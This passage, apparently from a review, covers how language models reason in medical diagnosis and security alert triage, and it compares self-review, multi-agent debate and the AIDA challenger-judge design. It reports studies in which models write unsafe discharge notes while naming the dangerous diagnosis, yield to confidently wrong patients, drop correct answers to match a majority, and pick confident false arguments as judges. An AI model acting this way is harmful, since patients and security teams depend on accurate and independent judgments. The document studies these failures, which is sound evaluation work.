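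One of the misleading requests described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts, and in some cases named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same answer. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 also pointed out the risk and then wrote the notes. So a model can state the dangerous explanation and still act on the harmless one, and in these cases a required counter-evidence field would have recorded the warning without changing the decision.

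*CLIMB* (2026), another medical test, used simulated consultations with patients who had two equally serious conditions. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other, even though the prompt told it not to stop at one diagnosis. A likely contributing cause is that models treat support for one diagnosis as evidence against the other. In the finance case, H1 and H2 can both be true, because an intruder may act during approved maintenance. Confirming the ticket shows that someone planned work that night, but not who ran the script. A prompt that asks for alternatives should therefore also ask whether more than one could be true.

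### Prompts on security and engineering work

Meng and colleagues tested their prompts on threat-intelligence tasks, such as linking an intrusion to a known group. They first sorted the models' failures into 15 types and then wrote fixes for each. Some fixes changed the instructions, and others changed which documents the model received. The table shows how often two of these failures occurred in general-purpose models.

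| Failure | No fix | New instructions | Better documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating an irrelevant detail as a cause | 13.6% | 5.7% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Confusion caused by conflicting reports | 25.4% | 14.6% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

New instructions worked better when the model was reasoning badly from adequate material. When the material was contradictory, changing it helped more than any instruction. Meng and colleagues apparently measured these gains on the same cases that had shown them what to fix, so a security team would probably see smaller ones.

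They also ran the "would the conclusion change?" question as an experiment instead of asking the model. A program makes several copies of the case, changes a detail that should be irrelevant in each, and calculates

consistency = copies that get the original answer ÷ all copies

For the finance alert, the copies might have a different department, computer name or calendar date but the same ticket and address. If the model still judged three of five copies to be "maintenance", the consistency would be 0.6, and a team could escalate any alert that scored below a chosen threshold. Meng and colleagues also used a weighted vote over the copies as the final answer, which improved GPT-5's scores on all 28 tasks by between 0.012 and 0.092 on scales from 0 to 1. The check can only find verdicts that depend on details that shouldn't matter, so it would miss a wrong verdict that was consistently based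 on a forged ticket.

The mining-truck system of Seegers and colleagues comes closer to an investigation, because it starts from a vague ticket and gigabytes of recordings. On 12 past incidents, it named the faulty file among its first three explanations in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single Claude Sonnet 5 agent with the same tools. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counter-evidence field, because the larger system also had several analysts, a shared timeline and a separate ranking step.

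In one of the incidents, an instruction to look for contradicting evidence did help. A tipping truck had finished unloading on a dangerous slope after a remote restart, and the person who filed the ticket blamed the choice of unloading spot. The analyst assigned to test that theory looked for evidence against it, traced the restart, and found that the safety check returned "safe" for a short time after each restart. Three other analysts who never saw the theory found the same fault, so the system would probably have found it anyway.

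### Giving up a right answer under pressure

A prompt that makes a model reconsider its answer can also make it abandon a correct one. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how far models yield to someone who is confidently wrong. GPT-4o mini played a patient and presented 1,273 medical exam cases to six models over three rounds of conversation. In one version, the patient described everything neutrally. In the other, the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis and stressed the facts that supported it, but the conversation still included the contrary facts.

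GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 72.8% to 65.8%. The weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the models yielded to the patient's belief than Zuo and colleagues' finding that more than a third of the errors matched it. With three wrong options, a third of random errors would match it too.

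They tried three prompts against this effect. One told the model to watch for bias in what the patient said, one to consider all relevant medical aspects, and one to separate objective facts from opinions before deciding. None helped much or reliably. Passing the finished conversation to a different model, o1-mini, for the diagnosis raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for most of the models. But o1-mini was built for careful reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from that rather than from using a model that had taken no part in the conversation. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones were least affected, so current models may do better.

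A change ticket can put the same kind of pressure on an investigator, because it contains a confident explanation written by someone else. In another of the truck incidents, the person who filed the ticket blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory and missed the fault. The larger system had removed the theory from the description that most of its analysts received, and one of them found the real cause. But removing such theories for good would be a mistake, because in a third incident only the analyst who had seen the reporter's theory produced the right explanation. An investigator of the finance alert could therefore form a first view from the logs and then open the ticket.

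This matters more if a model's first view is hard to change. Seegers and colleagues cite Riddell and colleagues' analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud failures. Once a model had formed an early theory or picked up a hint from its prompt, it rarely changed its explanation, even when later results contradicted it.

### Five designs on the same 1,247 alerts

The best evidence about security alerts comes from ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues' replayed company network. They tested five GPT-4.1 designs on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and gave each design the same live log search.

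- Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in a single pass.
- ReAct chooses each search after reading the result of the last one, up to five times.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times independently and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes questions that would check its verdict, answers them and then revises.

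The last two are forms of same-context review. The table shows the results, with some counts calculated from the rates and totals that Tsegai and colleagues published.

| Design | Attacks dismissed (of 225) | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 | 0.622 |
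| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% | 69 | 0.371 |

The simplest design did best, but it still missed two in five attack alerts. It dismissed 91 attacks and raised only one false alarm. Most security teams would accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

#### What the reviews did to the verdicts

Self-Refine's review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification's review changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 right ones wrong. The next table compares the verdicts before and after each review, and some of its figures are again calculated.

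| | Self-Refine before | Self-Refine after | Chain-of-Verification before | Chain-of-Verification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 116 | 110 | 121 | 67 |
| False alarms | 8 | 65 | 16 | 69 |
| F1 | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

In Self-Refine's review, 73 of the 95 changes turned a dismissal into an escalation. Most of the newly escalated alerts were harmless, and the review caught six fewer attacks despite the extra escalations.

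Chain-of-Verification's review dismissed 79 alerts that the first verdict had escalated, and escalated 78 mostly harmless alerts that the first verdict had dismissed. The number of attacks caught fell by almost half. Analysts received about as many alerts after the review (136) as before it (137), but attacks made up 49% of them instead of 88%.

The two reviews lowered accuracy partly because about 90% of the verdicts were already correct. Reversing verdicts at random would have overturned nine or ten correct ones for each wrong one it fixed. The reviews overturned about five, so they had some ability to spot errors. But a review improves accuracy only if more than half of its reversals are right, and about one in six of these were.

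In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones. Tsegai and colleagues cite earlier studies of reasoning problems in which models often failed to correct themselves. According to one of these studies, models are bad at finding their errors but can fix an error once told where it is. This supports using a review prompt that points to a particular weakness, such as the finance investigator's reliance on an unchecked ticket.

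#### Searches that return nothing

Investigators were much more likely to dismiss an attack alert when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attacks after finding no records. Search results changed the dismissal rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the designs dismissed nearly all of those alerts anyway.

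The more searches came back empty, the more likely the model was to dismiss the alert. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9% when two did. The model seems to treat each empty result as more evidence that the alert is harmless, but many of these results probably came from poorly written queries. The log store contained the alert itself, so a search with the right machine, rule and time window should normally have returned at least that record.

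The whole difference in missed attacks between Direct-Prompt and ReAct comes from attacks for which they found no records. The published rates imply that each design missed 47 attacks for which it had found records. They also imply that ReAct found no records for 70 attacks and dismissed 69 of them, while Direct-Prompt found none for 55 and dismissed 44, even though ReAct could search more often.

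These figures show an association, and some attacks may have been both hard to search for and hard to recognise. Tsegai and colleagues did not have the investigator retry its failed searches, which would have separated the two explanations. Still, the finding suggests a simple instruction that none of the five designs contained. After an empty search, the investigator should widen the time window or try another identifier, and record the result as "not found yet" until it has done so. In the finance case, it would look for other accounts on the same computer before counting the missing logins as evidence for maintenance.

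#### Effort before dismissing

Because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again, an investigator should search at least as thoroughly before dismissing an alert as before escalating it. The five designs did not do this consistently, making between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation.

The imbalance is clearer for searches that found something. ReAct averaged 0.92 of these before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Self-Consistency and Self-Refine showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Direct-Prompt showed none. So four of the five designs gathered less evidence before dismissing, which is the riskier verdict, and their instructions didn't ask them to gather more. These figures don't show that more searching would have changed the verdicts, because finding a suspicious record is itself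 a reason to escalate.

#### Disagreement between the designs

The five designs often missed different attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five, and all five dismissed the same 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. A team that ran every design and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would therefore have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts and escalated 14% of the harmless ones. That is a far better balance than any single design achieved, but it requires running all five on every alert.

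Self-Consistency combined its runs in the opposite way, by majority vote. Two of three runs had to favor escalation, so an attack that only one run found was not escalated. Self-Consistency missed slightly more attacks than one run of ReAct. Majority voting gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. For triage, a rule that lets one well-supported suspicion escalate the alert makes more sense.

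#### How far the results reach

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from directory enumeration, in which a program guesses the addresses of hidden web pages, and 94 came from scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. Only five came from other activity. Enumeration and scanning are an attacker's first steps, so we can learn little from these results about an intruder who is already inside with a stolen account, as in the finance case. All 225 alerts also came from one simulated campaign, and the 134 that Direct-Prompt escalated would have been enough to alert an analyst to the scanning.

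The test also had an unusual mix of alerts. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. The test therefore rarely required an investigator to tell an attack from harmless activity that had set off the same rule, which is the hardest part of ordinary triage. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which beats every design in the table, though nobody would know to use those rules before seeing the labels.

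Tsegai and colleagues chose this scenario because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available, and they ran each design once per alert. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and answers without long reasoning. A current model may search better and read empty results more sensibly, so the miss rates may well be out of date. But with any model, when most verdicts are correct, a reviewer has more correct verdicts to overturn by mistake than wrong ones to fix.

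None of the five designs used an ACH matrix, a list of alternatives or a devil's-advocate prompt, so the study tests only the general request to check one's own answer, the last row of the table of instructions. AIDA, a system Tsegai and colleagues built in response, assigns the challenge to a model that hasn't seen the investigator's reasoning.

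## Debate between several models

In a debate, several model instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise, whereas the reviews in ALERT-BENCH asked a model to reconsider its own verdict. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this form of debate in 2023 and reported gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. In the same year, Tian Liang and colleagues had two models take opposite sides before a judge. Both groups hoped that a model would notice mistakes in another's reasoning that it would overlook in its own.

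### The algorithm

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write out the procedure of Du and colleagues formally. With the common options added, it has five steps:

1. Each instance receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the others.
2. A program gives each instance the answers and reasoning that the others wrote in the previous round. If the text is too long, another model call summarises it.
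3. Each instance writes an updated answer.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or stops once the instances agree.
5. A majority vote or a judge produces the final answer.

If *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the answer of instance *i* in round *t*, and *M*ᵢ is its model, step 3 is

*a*ᵢ(*t*) = *M*ᵢ(question, the others' answers from round *t* − 1, *a*ᵢ(*t* − 1))

This formula adds no new information after the first round. That is fine for an exam question, which contains everything the models will get, but an investigator of the finance alert would need an extra step to search the logs again before revising its answer.

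Suppose three investigators look at that alert. Two find the change ticket and want to dismiss the alert. The third finds that another company computer contacted the same new address an hour later, and wants to escalate it. The debate goes well if the other two look up that record and change their verdicts, and badly if the third reads their confident accounts of the ticket and decides that the other computer must have been part of the planned work.

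### Variants

Designers have changed who argues, what they argue for and who decides:

- **Open debate.** All instances answer freely and may change their minds. This is the version of Du and colleagues.
- **Assigned sides.** One model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Liang and colleagues call the two debaters the angel and the devil.
- **One advocate for each hypothesis.** For the finance computer, one model would argue for maintenance, one for an intruder and one for a faulty script.
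- **Mixed models.** The debaters run on models from different companies, which should make them less likely to share a mistake.
- **A judge who sees only the evidence.** The judge reads the log records that the debaters cite, but not their arguments.

Assigning one advocate to each hypothesis, as EMR-ACH can also do, ensures that one of them argues for the intruder. But it also gives every explanation equal attention. In the earlier calculation, maintenance had a probability of 97% and the intruder 2%, and a judge who hears three equally polished cases could easily overlook that difference. Rhetoric can't sway a judge who sees only the evidence, but that judge may not notice why a record matters unless an advocate points it out.

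### Independent and shared errors

Any method that combines several answers depends on whether the instances make different mistakes. Suppose three investigators each miss 40% of attacks, about the rate of the best single design in ALERT-BENCH, and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses an attack when two or three of them dismiss it:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 35.2%

If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote misses 40%, like one investigator. Usually their mistakes are partly correlated, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. The last row of the table assumes that half the attacks are hard, with a miss rate of 70%, and half are easy, with a miss rate of 10%.

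| Errors of the three investigators | One alone | Majority vote | Escalate if any one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| Fully shared | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hard and easy attacks | 40% | 40.6% | 17.2% |

When some attacks are hard and others easy, the vote does slightly worse than one investigator, because a majority amplifies whichever verdict is more common. Voting therefore catches more of the easy attacks but misses more of the hard ones. This probably explains why the vote of three ReAct runs in ALERT-BENCH missed more attacks than a single run. If the runs' errors had been independent, voting would have raised the miss rate only from 51.6% to 52.4%, but the actual vote missed 54.2% of attacks.

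The five designs' errors were clearly not independent. Tsegai and colleagues found that all five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts and all five caught 32. If the errors had been independent, all five would have missed about 9 and caught about 4.

Discussion can improve on a vote only where the investigators disagree. In the independent case, two of the three are right at the start for 43.2% of attacks, and only one is right for 28.8%. If discussion rescues a share *r* of the attacks that the majority got wrong, and loses a share *l* of those it got right, then

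miss rate = 35.2% − 28.8% × *r* + 43.2% × *l*

If debate corrects half of the wrong majorities and overturns a tenth of the right ones, the miss rate is 25.1%. If it corrects a fifth and overturns a fifth, the miss rate is 38.1%, which is worse than the plain vote. Debate beats the plain vote here only if it corrects wrong majorities at more than one and a half times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

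### Comparisons with simpler methods

Early papers on debate often compared it only with a model that answered straight away. In 2024, Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. They tested mainly medical questions, so the result may not hold in other fields.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) compared five debate methods on nine sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It used four models from 2024, giving 36 combinations of model and question set. Most methods used about six model calls per question. No debate method beat the simplest alternative, a single model told to think step by step, in more than 20% of the combinations, and the angel-and-devil method never beat it.

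The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o mini. The vote takes the most common of several independent answers.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer straight away | 65.3% | 58.1% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| Think step by step | 80.7% | 62.8% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Vote | 82.1% | 66.3% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Open debate | 74.7% | 62.8% | 94.9% | 75.4% |
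| Angel, devil and judge | 75.5% | 60.5% | 90.9% | 51.9% |

Open debate scored higher than answering immediately in all four columns, which explains the early enthusiasm for it. But the vote matched or beat open debate in every column except MATH. Assigned opposition scored 20 points lower on MATH than answering immediately. Adding instances or rounds rarely changed these patterns.

The debate method AgentVerse scored 85.6% on a programming test, compared with 78.1% for step-by-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that AgentVerse also ran the programs and showed the models the results. The gain therefore probably came from testing the answers, and an investigator can do the equivalent by running another search.

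#### Equal compute

A debate among three instances over three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair baseline is a vote over nine independent answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison for 23 small open models from eleven families of developers, with 100 questions per task and 40 biographies. They scored the biographies by the share of checkable claims that were correct.

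| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate was clearly better than a single answer on three of the tasks. But the vote did as well as debate on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and better on the other two tasks. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, because every instance rereads the others' answers in every round. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit credited to debate comes from making several attempts. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

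Other studies had similar results, according to the list of controlled comparisons in *PACE* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings where both had the same token budget. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of models that use tools, a setup closer to an investigation. The advantage of multi-agent systems shrank as the single model got better, and they did worse than the single model once it scored above about 45%. However, their systems included other kinds of cooperation besides debate.

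Ferreira and colleagues also found a measurement error that could affect older studies. A debate transcript grows every round, and for five of their models it filled the space available for input and output. Those models then returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. One model's score on a test rose from 24% to 82% when it had more space. Correcting the error reduced debate's apparent deficit in one comparison from 1.8 points to almost nothing. Log searches return long results that can also fill this space, so a security team that runs debates should check for empty answers and escalate those alerts.

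### Correct answers lost in discussion

Wynn and colleagues compared the majority answer before discussion with the majority answer after two rounds. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. Each number in the table is an average over five sets of 100 questions.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
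| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across ten teams and three tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell for every team. The largest drop was 12 points on MMLU, for the team of one Llama and two Mistral instances. A weak member can therefore lower a team's accuracy more in a debate than in a vote, because in a debate it can also mislead the stronger members.

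Wynn and colleagues then tracked individual changes of answer. More instances changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way, and an instance was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other instance agreed with it. Telling the models that they would be rewarded for each correct answer and not for agreement did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them.

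Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite balance, with helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%. Their models were mostly newer, and some were trained for long reasoning. They also scored the last answer an instance gave, since debaters often quote one another before they conclude. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. In their tests, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but a vote did at least as well.

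Zhang and colleagues give an example of a debate that changed the majority answer even though no model instance offered new information. Three instances were asked to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer became "laughter".

#### Drift towards the majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give an answer they can see is wrong when everyone else in the room has given it. Language models show a similar pattern. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when groups of three began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases across the three models tested. By the twelfth round, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous. When instances reconsidered without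 seeing one another's answers, only about 36% of groups reached agreement.

Models that debate usually end up agreeing whether or not their verdict is right, so a unanimous verdict after a debate is weaker evidence than a human analyst may assume. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. In the same experiment, replacing one vote with that of a verifier, a model that checks the answer, corrected some mistakes before the debate but none afterwards, because the other votes were no longer close enough for one vote to change the result. A team that wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore save and check the first-round verdicts.

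Reconsidering the question and seeing the others' answer labels were enough to produce nearly all of the agreement in that experiment, so most of it did not come from persuasive reasoning. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes a related distinction between instances that change their answer because they yielded to the group, because they met a better argument, and because they would have changed their minds anyway. Studies that count every change towards the majority as conformity will overstate how common it is.

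The effect depends on how willing the models are to dissent. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a mathematical model with two quantities, the accuracy of a single instance and the rate at which instances withhold disagreement. In this model, discussion can beat a vote even when the first majority is wrong, but only if that rate is below a critical value. In the finance alert, the investigator who found the second computer therefore has to keep mentioning it, however many colleagues prefer the ticket explanation.

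Weak models seem particularly bad at correcting their biased starting positions during a debate. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that such models corrected only 3.6% of them.

### Judges and persuasive arguments

A judge takes no part in the discussion, so it faces less pressure to agree. But a persuasive argument can lead it to the wrong answer. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) in which one model stated a true answer calmly and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer with high confidence.

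Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a judge to supervise models that know more than it does. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Ferreira and colleagues note that, in this line of research, debate helps most clearly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

The two results are compatible. When both sides can read the evidence and expose each other's false claims, skill at arguing should help the side that is right. Agarwal and Khanna's test had only one round, so the calm debater had no chance to answer. A security investigation could fit either description, because the judge may receive the complete log records and have little to learn from the debaters, or receive only summaries and depend on them.

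In alert triage, debaters should cite log records by ID, as in an automated matrix, so that the judge can read the records too. A debater arguing that maintenance caused the alert could still call the maintenance ticket convincing, but the judge would see that nobody had checked who opened it. Citations don't help when the record itself is false.

### Repairs that supporters propose

#### Mixing models

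Zhang and colleagues want researchers to keep pursuing debate. They argue that people benefit from discussion because they know different things, whereas debating instances are usually copies of one model. They had each instance answer with either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random each time. Accuracy was 2.7% to 8.2% higher in relative terms, depending on the method, than the average for the same method run on each model separately.

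That average is easy to beat because it includes the weaker model. The best mixed team averaged 76.7% over the nine tests, and the published figures give an average of 77.0% for GPT-4o mini working alone with step-by-step reasoning. The mixed team was also not compared with a plain vote among the same two models.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using small models. They built 80 teams of three different models and let each team debate, then took a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and voting also had a small lead on a second set of questions. Mixed teams overturned more wrong majorities than teams made up of copies of one model (63.7% against 42.9%), but voting captured at least as much of the benefit of having different models. For most teams, the strength of the members mattered more than their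 variety.

Giving copies of one model different personalities did not work either. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who communicates in riddles, and tested teams with near-identical to very different personas. Any persona lowered accuracy compared with an ordinary debate, and the near-identical teams did worst, losing 4 to 7 points on the three tasks with room to improve. The drop was smaller for more capable models. Telling a model to "think like a sceptical detective" is therefore no substitute for using a different model or different evidence.

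#### Limiting what debaters see

If the investigators agree mostly because they see each other's verdicts, a designer could have each one share the records it found but withhold its verdict and reasoning until all have decided. AIDA, described in the next section, does part of this by hiding the investigator's private reasoning from the model that challenges it.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) presents another approach, DEAR, which trains instances to choose which of the others to take into account. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model. The "harmful conformity" columns show how often instances abandoned a right answer for the majority's wrong one.

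| Test | Accuracy, standard debate | Accuracy, DEAR | Harmful conformity, standard debate | Harmful conformity, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 94.0% | 43.3% | 12.5% |
| MATH-500 | 76.3% | 85.0% | 51.4% | 18.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.0% | 93.3% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 80.8% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

The gains on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA are more impressive than the others because DEAR did not train on questions of those kinds. Instances in a wrong minority also adopted the majority's right answer more often, so the method did not just make instances less likely to change their answers. But this comparison includes only debate methods, and standard debate often does only as well as a vote, so beating it is less impressive than it seems.

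#### Debating only after disagreement

Some designs skip the debate if the models' first answers agree. In triage, this would avoid most of the debates. Suppose three investigators each miss 40% of attacks and wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts, with independent errors. If a day's 1,000 alerts included 10 attacks, the investigators would disagree on about 148 alerts and debate only those.

Mistakes that all the investigators make are never debated. If their errors are independent, this happens in 6.4% of attacks, but the share is larger when investigators have the same blind spots, as the ALERT-BENCH designs did. The disagreement rule also can't protect a finance computer if all three investigators trusted the same forged ticket. Running a few searches on every alert, whatever the verdicts, would address this problem.

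### Debate in investigations

Zhang, Wynn, Ferreira and their colleagues measured only accuracy on exam questions, calculations, programs and biographies. Their comparisons included no alerts, fraud cases or threat reports, so they can't show whether debate would lower the miss rate in a security centre. A plain vote was a strong competitor to debate, though, so a test of debate should include one.

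ALERT-BENCH measures missed attacks, but none of its five standard designs uses debate. A better test would give the same investigators the same searches and compare a vote, a debate and a rule that escalates when any one investigator does.

In the root-cause system for mining trucks by Seegers and colleagues, the analysts work separately instead of debating. Each uses a different technique, such as fault trees or repeatedly asking "why", in its own session. The system then merges matching explanations, has a separate model rate them, and ranks an explanation higher if several analysts reached it independently. In nine of the 12 incidents, an expert accepted one of the top three explanations, and in eight of those nine, the highest-ranked accepted explanation had come from more than one analyst.

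Agreement is more informative here than after a debate, because no analyst had read another's answer. The analysts are still not fully independent, since they ran on the same model and worked from the same prepared timeline, and they may all miss an event the timeline leaves out. The study also measured whether the system found the faulty file and whether experts accepted the explanation. Every ticket described a real failure, so the study did not test whether the system could recognize a harmless event. The two experts disagreed widely, as one accepted a top explanation in nine incidents and the other in four.

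One reason to expect more from debate in investigations than in exams is that investigators can find different records, whereas exam debaters all read the same question and can exchange only reasoning. If one investigator searches the login history and another the network traffic, each can give the other evidence it didn't have. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that most existing tests need only a single piece of knowledge per question. However, investigators could also pass on their evidence through a shared list of records, without any argument. An experiment would have to compare debate with a shared list to find out whether the discussion adds anything.

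## A separate challenger, a judge and a stricter rule for closing a case

After testing the five standard designs, Tsegai and colleagues built a sixth, AIDA, published in October 2026. It combines a shared list of records with one short argument about them. One model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, another looks for faults in that verdict, and a third decides. On the same 1,247 alerts, and with the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier design. Most of that improvement seems to come from how the first model gathers and judges evidence, and very little from the argument.

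### How AIDA handles an alert

AIDA has four parts. Three are language models with separate prompts: a strategist, a challenger (the "Adversary" in the paper) and a judge. The fourth, the executor, is ordinary code that runs log searches. They communicate through a ledger, a record that they can add to but never edit. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The program enters the alert in the ledger.
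2. The strategist either requests a search or commits to a verdict, citing the entries that support it and giving a confidence from 0 to 1. The executor runs each search and enters the result. After five searches, the strategist has to commit.
3. The challenger reads the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the strategist's reasoning. It enters an objection and rates its strength from 0 to 1.
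4. The judge reads the verdict, the objection and the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or names the missing information and sends the case back to step 2, with five more searches. In the third round it has to decide.

The strategist commits to a verdict before anyone objects, so the challenger has a fixed claim to examine. Tsegai and colleagues hide the strategist's reasoning from the challenger because models that reviewed their own verdicts in ALERT-BENCH mostly made them worse. The challenger can agree, or it can object that evidence in the ledger contradicts the verdict or that specific missing information could change it. It runs no searches of its own.

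The executor distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed, so a broken query can't be mistaken for an empty result.

For the finance computer, the strategist might settle on "maintenance" and cite the change ticket. A good challenger would object that nobody had checked who opened the ticket, and that the only search for later logins covered one account. The judge could then order a second round to check both points.

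### The mail logins

Tsegai and colleagues publish a shortened record of one investigation. The alert was for a successful login to the company's mail server from an address inside the network. The strategist found seven successful logins to the same account from the same address within three minutes. It interpreted these as the work of a script using someone's credentials and committed to "attack" with a confidence of 0.95.

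The challenger objected that the ledger contained no failed logins or logins from outside the network, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same trace. It rated this objection at 0.85. The judge agreed and dismissed the alert with a confidence of 0.90. Its stated reasons were that the ledger held no concrete evidence of an attack and that the account's login history was complete enough to close the case.

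The dismissal was correct, but an intruder who controlled a computer inside the network and had the right password would also produce successful logins from an internal address. The published record doesn't mention a search that could distinguish an intruder's logins from harmless ones, such as checking whether the account had logged in at this pace on other days. The gap did no harm in this test, because all 433 sampled alerts from that detection rule were harmless.

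### When to close an alert

A closing rule is the standard of evidence that an alert must meet before anyone may dismiss it. One such rule follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, C_miss the cost of dismissing an attack, and C_alarm the cost of escalating harmless activity. Dismissing the alert costs *p* × C_miss on average, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) × C_alarm. Dismissing is cheaper when

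*p* × C_miss < (1 − *p*) × C_alarm

which rearranges to

*p* < C_alarm ÷ (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the investigator should close an alert only when the probability of an attack is below 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The probability of an intruder on the finance computer was 2.2% with the ticket and 14% without it, so the investigator should close the alert in the first case and escalate it in the second. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision.

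The formula compares only two options, but an investigator can also keep searching. At 2.2%, dismissing the finance alert carries an expected harm equal to about 0.4 false alarms (0.022 × 20), and a check that settled the question would remove all of it. The investigator should therefore call the person named on the ticket if the call is less of a burden than 0.4 of a false alarm, even though the alert already meets the closing rule.

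#### AIDA's rule in words

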